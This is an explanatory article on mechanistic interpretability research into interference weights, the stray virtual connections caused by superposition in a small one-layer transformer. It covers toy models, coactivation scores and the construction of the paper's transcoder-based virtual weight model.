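# Interference weights in a tiny language model: how Anthropic measured them and what it found

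## What interference weights are and what the paper set out to find

An interference weight is a connection inside a neural network that does nothing for the network's behaviour or makes it slightly worse. It exists only because many connections have to share too little room. Such weights appear when a researcher rewrites a network as direct links between units that a person can interpret. Some are large, so they look like part of what the network has learned. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published on 21 August 2026, Nicholas L. Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson set out to find and measure these weights in a small network of their own. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

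The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from the inside how a neural network computes its answers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A program's code stays the same whatever its input. A network's weights are the closest equivalent, because they are numbers set during training and then fixed. Its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, change with the text. Someone who could read the weights would therefore have a description of the network that holds in every context. Turner and colleagues call such a description global and treat it as an ambitious hope for the field.

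### From text to prediction in one layer

The paper's network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with only one layer. Its only task is to predict the next piece of text. In one of the paper's examples, the text so far ends in the "IN" of ACETYLCHOLINE, and the correct next piece is "E".

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from the model's vocabulary of 4,096 entries. An embedding table turns each token into a list of 256 numbers, and the network adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text. Every later part of the network multiplies this vector by a matrix to get its input, then adds its output back to the vector.

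An attention head moves information between positions. At "IN" it computes a set of proportions, adding up to one, over the current token and all the earlier ones. It then combines information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the stream, which lets the earlier fragments of the word affect the prediction. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and adds the result back to the stream along the neuron's own direction.

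At the end an unembedding matrix converts the stream into 4,096 logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Only the differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. A token whose logit is 15 below the highest has a probability of at most about three in ten million, and raising that logit by 3 still leaves the probability below one in a hundred thousand. So a strong connection can have almost no visible effect.

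Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats. If p is one half, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats. A model that gave all 4096 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of ln 4096, about 8.32 nats, on every token.

### Superposition

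The weights of such a network are hard to interpret one at a time because many neurons appear to be polysemantic. They respond to several unrelated things, so a weight into or out of one has no single meaning. Researchers therefore look for features, units that each respond to one recognisable thing in the text. But a network can hold more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks and artificial data. When every feature was active much of the time, the networks kept the most important ones in separate directions and dropped the rest, but when features were rarely active, the networks fitted in extra ones by letting their directions overlap. This packing is called superposition, and the overlap is called interference.

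A small case shows the arithmetic. Take three features and only two dimensions. Three arrows in a plane cannot all stand at right angles to one another, and the most even arrangement leaves 120 degrees between each pair:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To store a set of active features, the network adds up their arrows. To read one feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow. Multiplying the two steps together gives a table of direct connections from each feature that goes in to each feature that comes out:

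| | out: feature 1 | out: feature 2 | out: feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| in: feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| in: feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| in: feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A perfect table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The entries of −0.5 are unwanted and equal the cosine of 120 degrees. Training cannot remove them all while keeping three features at full strength, because the perfect table has rank three and any table that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two.

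The stray entries do more damage when more features are active together, so packing is worthwhile when features are rarely active at the same time. If feature 1 is active alone, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, restores the correct 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are active together, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature comes back at half strength. If all three are active, the outputs all cancel to zero.

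### From features to weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives the same table a second interpretation. Its nine entries are also the effective weights of a very simple circuit that should copy each feature to itself. They are virtual weights, which means that each one is the direct connection between two units, calculated by multiplying together the matrices that lie between them. Virtual weights are not listed among the network's own parameters.

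Virtual weights make sense in a transformer because the residual stream is a plain sum, as Elhage and colleagues explained in 2021. Any part that adds to the stream has a linear connection to any later part that reads from it. The simplest example is the product of the embedding table and the unembedding matrix, which has one virtual weight for each pair of current token and possible next token. These weights help to represent which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With a vocabulary of 4,096, there are about 16.8 million of them. The two matrices that are multiplied to produce them hold only about 2.1 million numbers, and training cannot change one virtual weight without changing others.

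This crowding of connections is called weight superposition. A short note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) shows that the overlap between two connections equals the overlap between their sources multiplied by the overlap between their targets. Suppose that two successive layers each hold three features in the triangular arrangement above, and that the network needs just one connection between them, of strength 1, from feature 1 to feature 1. The obvious matrix for this also creates the eight other possible connections, four of strength −0.5 and four of strength 0.25. Some of these may be useful, and the rest are noise. For example, if the network also needs a connection from feature 2 to feature 2, the stray 0.25 supplies part of it. Olah observed that weights, unlike features, seem able to interfere constructively in this way.

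Turner and colleagues define interference weights as linear interactions between interpretable components, through the low-dimensional residual stream, that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In the triangle, the −0.5 between features 1 and 2 is irrelevant if they never occur in the same place, because the ReLU sets it to zero. If they sometimes occur together, it is harmful, because it halves both signals. One example in the trained network is the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token, which favours "utions" even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

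The definition judges each weight by what it does on a given body of text, so a weight can count as interference on ordinary text and still matter on strange text. Interference weights are real connections, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues also considered a different definition, which compares each weight with an ideal value that the network failed to reach.

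### Why better features do not solve the problem

Much interpretability research has gone into extracting cleaner features, but even perfect features would have interference weights between them. The three features in the triangle are exact by construction, yet the entries between them are still −0.5 because the three features have to pass through two dimensions.

The same reasoning applies to larger sets of arrows. For n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of all the dot products, including each arrow's product with itself, add up to at least n²/m. For the triangle this minimum is 4.5, and the triangle meets it. For 4,096 arrows in 256 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two different arrows cannot fall below about 0.06. That is far smaller than the triangle's 0.5, but each arrow now overlaps with up to 4,095 others. A language model does not need a table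 of ones and zeros, and some of what it needs may fit into few dimensions without loss, so this figure only illustrates the pressure toward interference. The amount in a trained model has to be measured.

Two publications from late 2026 question the usual account of neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that architectural problems and weak tools, rather than superposition, explain the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. If they are right, neurons may be better units of analysis than many researchers assumed. The argument about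 virtual weights would still hold, because it requires only a narrow residual stream with many units on either side. For example, the link from "IN" to "utions" joins two vocabulary entries without involving a neuron, and it could be found without extracting any features.

### One prompt or every prompt

Anthropic's researchers had earlier found a way to avoid interference weights, but only by analyzing one prompt at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps by which a model arrives at its output for a particular prompt. One prompt named a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and stopped after the first letter of its acronym. The graph traced paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the model's completion, "DAG". For features that connect directly through the residual stream, the strength of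 a link in the graph is the virtual weight multiplied by the source feature's activation on that prompt, so an inactive feature contributes zero. In the largest version, an average of 235 out of 30 million features are active at each token, so nearly all the stray connections drop out of the graph.

Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their "primary motivation" for studying attribution graphs. But an attribution graph shows how features interact on only one prompt, and the method holds each head's attention pattern fixed at what it was on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues write that the long-term goal of such research is a set of interpretable units whose connections are valid everywhere, and they concede that an attribution graph is valid only locally. A global description has to account for every virtual weight, whether or not the features it connects are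 ever active together. It therefore requires finding the interference weights and removing them, in the hope that a smaller set of meaningful connections remains.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-term agenda of fully understanding networks towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

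In the tiny model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful virtual weights at every size, so the largest weights are not reliably the ones that matter. Most virtual weights affect the output so little that removing them barely raises the loss. The weights with the greatest effect are overwhelmingly helpful. The helpful weights still outnumber the original transformer's parameters, so the researchers suspect that a sparse and readable description will require a different set of units.

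## Earlier attempts: a toy model and coactivation statistics

### Hints in a one-layer model

The first signs of interference weights in a language model appeared in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study of features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild its input from a few active units out of a large set, and those units serve as the features. The set they examined most closely had 4,096 features.

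Each feature in this model has a logit weight for every token in the vocabulary. This is a virtual weight from the feature to the output, roughly the amount by which one unit of the feature's activation raises or lowers that token's logit. For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, most of these weights cluster around zero, and a few strongly positive ones form a second cluster. The weights in the second cluster belong to Hebrew characters and the byte fragments that begin them, the tokens a Hebrew feature should promote.

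The feature for base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary letters and digits, also has a second hump, but it overlaps the first. One reason is that base64 strings contain tokens that are common elsewhere. The token "fr", for example, already gets some probability from its use as an abbreviation for French, so a modest weight is appropriate, about as large as the noise. No cutoff by size would separate the tokens that belong to base64 from the rest.

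Bricken and colleagues were able to tell the humps apart by using a second transformer, trained with the same settings and data but a different random seed. They extracted its features and matched each feature in the first model with the one in the second that fired on the most similar text. The activations of the two Arabic-script features had a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. The second correlation is low because, in a scatter plot of one set of weights against the other, only the Arabic tokens cluster where both models have large positive weights, while all the other tokens form a shapeless cloud around zero. The researchers guessed that the cloud was "weight interference".

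The most extreme case reported was a feature for identifiers of articles in the journal PLOS ONE, such as "@pone.0082392". It fires on "pone" and predicts the full stop that follows. The feature's activations in the two models have a correlation of 0.98, but its logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token with a large weight in both models.

Disagreement between seeds shows that training did not settle the value of these weights, but it does not show that they are useless, since two networks could do the same job in different ways. Bricken and colleagues suggested that most of the cloud might be harmless because a feature's effect on a token hardly matters if other parts of the model have already made that token unlikely. They also compared features in a way that takes this into account, multiplying each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that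 came next. On that measure, features that fired on the same text in the two models generally helped to predict the same tokens.

### Large weights between features that never fire together

Ameisen and colleagues met the same problem in deeper networks when they tried to go from single prompts to a global description. Much of their evidence comes from 18L, an 18-layer research model. They replaced its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of every MLP from that layer on. The virtual weight from a source feature s to a later target feature t is therefore a dot product:

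V(s→t) = (sum of s's output vectors at the layers before t) · (t's input vector)

One feature in 18L promotes the names of games. When the researchers ranked its connections by the size of the virtual weight, many of the top features had no clear relation to games. Another feature for game names and one for ultimate frisbee were among the few that made sense.

One remedy was to study only a narrow set of texts. For addition problems with numbers up to 99, researchers kept only the features that fired on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable, but describing the circuits for addition is still far from describing the whole model.

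Their other remedy was to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic about how the two features fire. Write aₛ and aₜ for the activations of the source and the target, E for the average over all the tokens in a dataset, and 1(aₜ > 0) for a quantity that is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = E[1(aₜ > 0) · aₛ] · V(s→t)

This is the average contribution that the source makes to the target through the residual stream, counting only tokens where the target is active. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues also defined a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target fires strongly. They called it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

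TWERA = (E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]) · V(s→t)

The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to the target's activation. Dividing by E[aₜ] also keeps a target from scoring low merely because it rarely activates.

Some invented numbers show how the two scores behave. Suppose that a target fires on one token in 10,000, always with an activation of 1, and that four sources connect to it:

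| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activation when the target fires | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires whenever the target does | 0.2 | 5 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| never fires with the target | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fires on every token | 0.01 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| keeps the target silent whenever it fires | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated source has a large virtual weight but drops out, as intended. Ranking the connections of the game feature in 18L by TWERA similarly removed many unrelated concepts and left far more connections that made sense.

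The table also shows two faults in the scores. First, the source that fires on every token gets a fairly high TWERA despite its tiny virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues found in practice that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, so the score was reordering the connections by coactivation as well as removing large stray weights. Second, both scores count only tokens on which the target is active, so they miss the effect of the inhibitory source, which is the strongest of the four but works by keeping the target inactive. A completely effective inhibitor would therefore score the same as an unrelated feature.

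To see how common the problem was, the researchers sampled 1,000 features of 18L, equally across layers, from those that had appeared in their graphs of addition problems. They computed every virtual weight into and out of these features, then checked across about 150 million tokens whether the two features each weight connects were ever active on the same token. (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this check to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix it cites describes 18L.) If two features are never active together, a positive weight between them has almost certainly had no effect on the target, because it contributes nothing when the source is inactive and too little to activate the target when the source is active.

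Most of the weights were small, and most of the small ones were unused, meaning they joined features that never fired together. Even among the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile (roughly the top one in a million), a significant proportion were unused. Large negative weights were often unused too, which is unsurprising because a strong inhibitory weight may itself keep the target feature silent.

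Ameisen and colleagues called this suggestive of interference but "not conclusive proof", because the sample could have missed rare text on which a connection matters. The check also counts a positive weight as used if its target is active at least some of the time when its source is. A positive weight can do harm only under that condition, so all harmful positive weights count as used. Coactivation can therefore identify irrelevant weights, but it cannot separate harmful ones from helpful ones.

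### A toy model with a known answer

Nobody knows which connections ought to exist in a language model, so Olah and colleagues studied small, artificial networks where the correct connections are known in advance. They published the work as an informal note and asked readers to give it no more weight than preliminary results mentioned at a lab meeting.

Their first network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and must return each feature unchanged. Each feature is active 2% of the time, so on average two are active at once. The network uses the same matrix to compress the features and to recover them, as in the triangle above. Of the 10,000 virtual weights, the 100 that connect a feature to itself are real, and the other 9,900 would ideally be zero. If the 100 arrows have length 1, the typical stray weight is at least 0.2, by the bound given earlier.

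The researchers stopped training the toy model early because that made it look more like the 2023 language model. A histogram of its weights had the same general shape as the one for the Hebrew feature, and in the toy model they could check which weights were in each hump by removing each weight and measuring the loss. When they trained a second copy from a different seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the stray weights in one were independent of those in the other. With longer training, the stray weights became more structured but still did not match between copies.

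Weight superposition can therefore produce the patterns that Bricken and colleagues saw, but other causes could produce similar plots, so it may not be what produced them. The first network is also too easy to clean up. Its real weights are larger than its stray ones, so discarding the small weights is enough, which would not work for the base64 feature.

The second network has a harder task. It takes 128 features x, passes them through 16 dimensions, and must imitate

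y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where v is −0.1 for every output and A is a known table of 128 by 128 weights. A consists of eight blocks of 16 features each, with no connections between blocks. Within a block about one entry in ten is non-zero, with a random value between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 real connections out of 16,384. Each input is active 30% of the time, so about 38 are active at once and have to share the 16 dimensions. The network uses separate matrices to go down to 16 dimensions and back up, because A, unlike a table that copies each feature to itself, need not be symmetric.

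Here the real and stray weights overlapped strongly in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues had to search for such a case. With many choices of A, the networks all converged on the same arrangement or split between two very different ones, and neither outcome resembled a language model. They also found no version that kept the desired pattern when trained to convergence. The toy model therefore shows that the overlap can occur, but gives little reason to expect it in every network.

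In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) at Stanford rebuilt the second network from its written description. They could match its behaviour consistently only after one change, freezing the feature-compression matrix at its initial values and training the rest. Their network could not learn a better way to pack the features, so some of its interference may come from that restriction.

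In a further experiment, Olah and colleagues dropped the assumption that features occur independently. They made two groups of 100 features and let only one group be active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little harm. Large weights between unrelated features are then a by-product of packing features efficiently. This agrees with the unused connections in 18L, although the strongest evidence there came from positive weights.

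### Two definitions of interference

With a known table A there is an obvious way to define interference, as the gap between each learned weight and its ideal value:

learned weight = ideal weight + interference

The alternative is the definition given earlier, which judges a weight by what it does. To apply it, remove one weight, measure the loss again, and take the difference:

ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

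If ΔL is positive, the weight helps. If it is zero or negative, the weight is interference.

The two definitions can disagree. If a weight should be 0.8 but the network has learned 0.5, the first definition splits it into a real part of 0.8 and interference of −0.3, while the second counts the whole weight as real because removing it would make the loss worse. If a weight should be zero but is 0.2, and happens to make up for a shortfall elsewhere, it is pure interference by the first definition but helpful by the second.

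The first definition is the better match for the idea of noise added to an intended circuit. It allows a weight to be partly real, and it does not depend on which other weights happen to be present. Its weakness is the ideal table, which nobody has for a language model. One might try to obtain it by writing the network out as its virtual weights and training those directly, free of the narrow residual stream, so that the stray weights disappear. Olah and colleagues pointed out several obstacles:

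- Extracted features are rarely perfect, so some stray weights slightly lower the loss, and training would keep them unless it included a small penalty.
- If training can change several matrices at once, it may use the extra room to create new features that mix unrelated things.
- Training may also add connections that the original network never had, or enlarge real weights that compression had shrunk.

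The result could be a good model without describing the original one. They suggested leaving the values of the existing virtual weights unchanged and learning only which weights to keep, with a small penalty for each one kept.

The second definition can be applied with only the network and some text, but Arora and colleagues object that removing weights one at a time ignores how they interact. For example, an output might have the correct value of 1 while two of its weights, which always act together, contribute +0.5 and −0.5. Removing either one makes the output wrong by 0.5, so both weights count as helpful, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged.

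Turner and colleagues adopted the second definition in 2026. It lets them classify individual weights of the trained model without looking for a hidden set of "real" weights behind them. The toy model gave some support for this choice, because a weight's effect on the loss there predicted whether it belonged to the circuit that the network was imitating. The objection about interactions still applies to their work, so knowing which weights are harmful individually does not establish the effect of removing them all together.

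### Testing cheap scores against the loss

Both definitions are impractical for large models. A transcoder with 10 million features has 100 trillion pairs of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that a full account of a large model will need billions of features. The first definition would require storing and training a weight for each pair, and the second would require measuring the loss separately for each pair.

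The researchers therefore used the toy model to test four scores that are easier to compute: the virtual weight itself, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and measured how well each score identified the real weights. The usual test plots precision, the share of selected weights that are real, against recall, the share of real weights that are selected. Recall counts every real weight equally, though removing some raises the loss far more than removing others. When the researchers replaced recall with the sum of the selected weights' individual effects on the loss, the results looked much more promising, because the scores can find the weights responsible for most of the effect even if they miss many minor ones.

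The results for these four scores, which take little compute, were less favourable in the replication by Arora and colleagues, which compared them with two other methods. Expected Gradients estimates each weight's importance from the slope of the loss. The other method, the replication's own, uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of the weights so that the network works as well as possible for any number of weights kept. Both methods far outperformed the four scores, whether judged against the known table A or by the effect of removing single weights.

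They then removed all but the top-ranked weights at once and measured the loss. With the learned ranking, removing some of the weights brought the loss below that of the intact network. This is direct evidence that a set of virtual weights in the toy network was harmful in combination. But the method has to learn a number for every virtual weight, so it still has the problem of scale.

Another idea was to reverse the compression, as engineers do when they recover a sparse signal from a few measurements. That requires the compressed weights to be sums of the original ones, which Olah had assumed in his 2023 note on weight superposition. He and his colleagues later found a simple counterexample. Two features that never occur together share one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values, and the circuit must double each of them. Doubling either one takes a weight of 2.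 If compressed weights were sums, the shared weight would be 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features. The compressed weight here is closer to a maximum than to a sum, so standard recovery methods would fail.

By the end of 2025, published work had measured the harm a weight did only in toy networks, using artificial data and circuits that researchers had written themselves. For transformers trained on real text, the evidence consisted of large, puzzling weights and statistics about which features fire together. Turner and colleagues concede that they had called these weights interference "without further evidence". No published study had shown that removing a particular virtual weight from such a transformer improved its predictions.

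## Building a small transformer and writing out its virtual weights

To test what a single virtual weight does, a researcher has to remove it without changing the others. Editing the transformer's own parameters cannot do that, because each parameter affects many virtual weights. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transformer small enough to write out as separate virtual weights, and designed it so that the written-out version would make exactly the same predictions as the original.

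### The transformer

A one-layer model takes in tokens and outputs logits for tokens, both of which people can already read, so the MLP is the main place where a poor choice of units could confuse the results. A single layer also keeps the arithmetic simple. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream just before the unembedding, so each neuron has a linear effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is true of the last MLP in any network.

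The stream has 256 dimensions. The model has four attention heads, each with 64 dimensions, and an MLP with 1,024 ReLU neurons. It takes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The embedding and unembedding tables together hold 2,097,152 parameters, the MLP has 524,288 and the heads have 262,144, for a total of 2,883,584.

The vocabulary is small because many tables of virtual weights have a row and a column for every token, so their size grows with the square of the vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so a single table for one attention head had about 2.5 billion entries. Turner and colleagues made their vocabulary by cutting the tokenizer of an existing model, Pleias-1.2B, to its first 4,096 entries.

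The model encodes each token's position as a vector from a fixed table of sines and cosines. It adds this vector to the token's embedding, so positions enter the residual stream the same way tokens do and can be treated as separate inputs. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which act inside the attention heads and add no position vector to the stream.

The model also has no biases, the constants that layers usually add to their outputs. This makes little difference, because a network can reproduce the effect of biases with a stream dimension that always equals one.

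Leaving out normalization matters more. Nearly all large language models rescale the stream whenever a layer reads from it, dividing by a measure of how large its numbers are at that position. Suppose two components add (3, 0) and (0, 4) to a two-dimensional stream, and the next layer divides by the root mean square. For the combined stream (3, 4) this is 3.54, so the first component's 3 becomes 0.85. Without the second component, it would become 1.41. With normalization, the strength of each connection therefore depends on everything else in the stream, and no fixed product of matrices can describe it.

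Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). A standard shortcut estimates an attention head's direct effect on a logit by treating the scaling as fixed. They compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream, and the typical discrepancy was about 49% of the effect's size. They then replaced the scaling with a constant, fine-tuning the model as they went, and the discrepancy fell to zero. Anyone repeating the tiny-model work with normalization left in should expect a similar mismatch between the sum of the paths and the real logits.

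### The training run

The training text comes from *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of about two trillion tokens of text and code that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Turner and colleagues kept the documents labelled as English or code. Some text in other languages evidently remained, since the transcoder later learned features for Chinese and French. The researchers split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and held back the tenth for testing.

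The model was trained for 11,933 steps, in one pass over 95,464 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is about 98 million tokens, roughly 0.005% of the full collection. Training used the Adam optimizer without weight decay, a common addition that steadily shrinks the parameters.

The training loss fell from 8.93 nats to about 3.33 and was still falling when the run ended, so further training might have changed which weights were harmful. The loss on held-out text was 3.38 nats, the same as for a model that always narrowed the next token down to about 29 equally likely candidates. The two losses are close, as expected after a single pass through the data.

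### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

The 1,024 neurons could have served as the units between tokens and logits, and Elhage and colleagues had already worked out the matrix products for that case. But researchers have found neurons in very small models hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

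A sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's output would give more readable units, but it would leave the MLP in place. Each feature would depend on many neurons, each with its own cutoff, so the connection from a token to the feature would change from one input to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by training a transcoder, a wider and sparser network that replaces the MLP. A transcoder feature's inputs and outputs all pass through fixed weights.

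Turner and colleagues gave their transcoder 4,096 features, four for every neuron. It takes the same 256 numbers x that the MLP reads and computes

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

transcoder output = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature activations. Each feature has one row of W_enc, the direction in the stream that it responds to, and one column of W_dec, the direction that it adds to the stream when active.

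JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works better than an ordinary ReLU. Suppose a feature's input is 5 when the feature is present and can be anything up to 1 when it is absent. A ReLU would let the weak false signals through. Lowering the bias by 1 would remove them but also cut the true signal to 4. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the false signals and keeps the true signal at 5.

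Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

‖MLP output − transcoder output‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes inaccurate imitation. The second is the sparsity penalty, where dᵢ is the column of W_dec for feature i and λ sets the penalty's strength. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty and leave the output unchanged by halving every activation and doubling every column.

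At the start of training, each feature was active on roughly half of the inputs. λ then rose steadily from 0 to 2. The run used about 1.6 billion activation vectors, nearly 17 times the number of tokens used to train the transformer.

### The error term

A transcoder never imitates the MLP perfectly. Some of the error may come from the penalty, because it reduces how strongly features activate as well as how many do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by penalizing only the number of active features.

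To correct for the remaining difference, Turner and colleagues subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's on every token, call the result e, multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U, and add the product to the logits. The virtual weight model therefore reproduces the original predictions exactly. But the correction is not part of any virtual weight and the researchers do not score it, so their measurements leave out anything the MLP does that the transcoder misses.

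The exact match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the correction would supply the MLP's entire output. One can measure how much the correction contributes by leaving it out and seeing how much the loss rises, which is how Dunefsky and colleagues evaluated their transcoders. A large rise would mean that the weights into and out of the features describe only part of the MLP's computation.

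### The six families of virtual weights

With the transcoder in place, every path through the model connects units that are easier to name: tokens, positions, features and logits. The virtual weights fall into six families, depending on which units they connect and whether the connection passes through an attention head.

Four of the six families begin with tokens, and the QK family has tokens at both ends. In the paper, "tokens" here includes positions. The model's input at each place in the text becomes a list of 5,120 numbers, with 4,096 entries for the vocabulary and 1,024 for the positions. Two entries are 1 and the rest are 0. For "IN" in seventh place, the entries for "IN" and position seven are 1. Multiplying this list by W_EP, which is the embedding table and the position table side by side, gives the starting value of the stream.

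The families that involve attention come in two kinds, corresponding to two pairs of matrices in each head. The query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K together determine how much one position in the text attends to another. The value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O determine what the head carries over from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit.

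| Family | What each weight connects | Matrices multiplied | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | current token or position to a possible next token | W_U W_EP | 20,971,520 |
| Tokens→Features | current token or position to a feature | W_enc W_EP | 20,971,520 |
| Features→Logits | feature to a possible next token | W_U W_dec | 16,777,216 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | attended token or position to a possible next token, for each head | W_U W_O W_V W_EP | 83,886,080 |
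| Tokens→OV→Features | attended token or position to a feature, for each head | W_enc W_O W_V W_EP | 83,886,080 |
| QK | current token or position to an attended one, for each head | W_EPᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_EP | 104,857,600 |
| Total | | | 331,350,016 |

The counts follow from the sizes of the tables. Tokens→Logits has 5,120 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Each OV family has four tables of that size, one per head, and QK has four tables of 5,120 by 5,120. The attention heads hold 9% of the transformer's parameters but account for 82% of the virtual weights.

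Weights in these tables can be informative by themselves. Dunefsky and colleagues computed the equivalent of the Tokens→Features weights for a feature in GPT-2 Small. The tokens with the largest weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. They could make that guess without looking at any text that activated the feature.

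To make a prediction, the virtual weight model first computes attention. The score between the current place and an earlier one is the sum of four QK weights, because each place has both a token and a position. For each head, the model divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64) and applies a softmax to turn them into attention proportions.

It then averages the input lists in those proportions. Turner and colleagues call the result the moved tokens. Suppose the text so far is "the dog saw the" and a head on the final "the" puts 0.5 of its attention on the first "the", 0.2 on "dog" and 0.3 on the final "the" itself. The moved-token list has 0.2 in the entry for "dog" and 0.8 in the entry for "the", which combines the attention to both occurrences. Each position has its own entry, so the list also has 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for positions one, two and four.

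The Tokens→Features weights act on the current input list and the Tokens→OV→Features weights act on the moved tokens. Their sum, plus the feature's bias, goes through the JumpReLU. Leaving aside constants from the transcoder's output bias, the logits are then

logits = (Tokens→Logits) x + Σₕ (Tokens→OV→Logits)ₕ mₕ + (Features→Logits) f + W_U e

where x now stands for the current input list, mₕ for the moved tokens of head h, f for the feature activations and e for the transcoder's error. Before anyone removes a weight, these logits should agree with the transformer's own up to rounding, which gives anyone rebuilding the model a simple test of the code.

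### Why the weights cannot all be independent

The virtual weight model has about 115 times as many weights as the transformer has parameters. Multiplying matrices adds no information, so most of these weights cannot vary freely.

The clearest case is Tokens→Logits, the product of W_U, which has 4,096 rows and 256 columns, and W_EP, which has 256 rows and 5,120 columns. Each column of the product lists the 4,096 logit weights of one token or position. It is a sum of the 256 columns of W_U, weighted by the 256 numbers in the matching column of W_EP. Because all 5,120 columns are sums of the same 256 columns, the rank of the product is at most 256. An unrestricted matrix of that size could have a rank of 4,096.

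For the token "IN", this means that training has 256 numbers to set 4,096 weights. If the unembedding is held fixed, training can freely choose the weights from "IN" to at most 256 next tokens, and those determine the other 3,840. Training can change the unembedding too, but all tokens share it. The 256 numbers for "IN" also affect Tokens→Features, both OV families and QK, because the embedding table appears in all of those products.

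Each attention head projects the residual stream down to 64 dimensions, so its OV and QK tables each have a rank of at most 64.

### Faults in the features and heads

An exact copy of the transformer can still describe it poorly if the units do not each correspond to a single, recognisable thing. Turner and colleagues report that several of their transcoder features are polysemantic and that the four heads probably are too.

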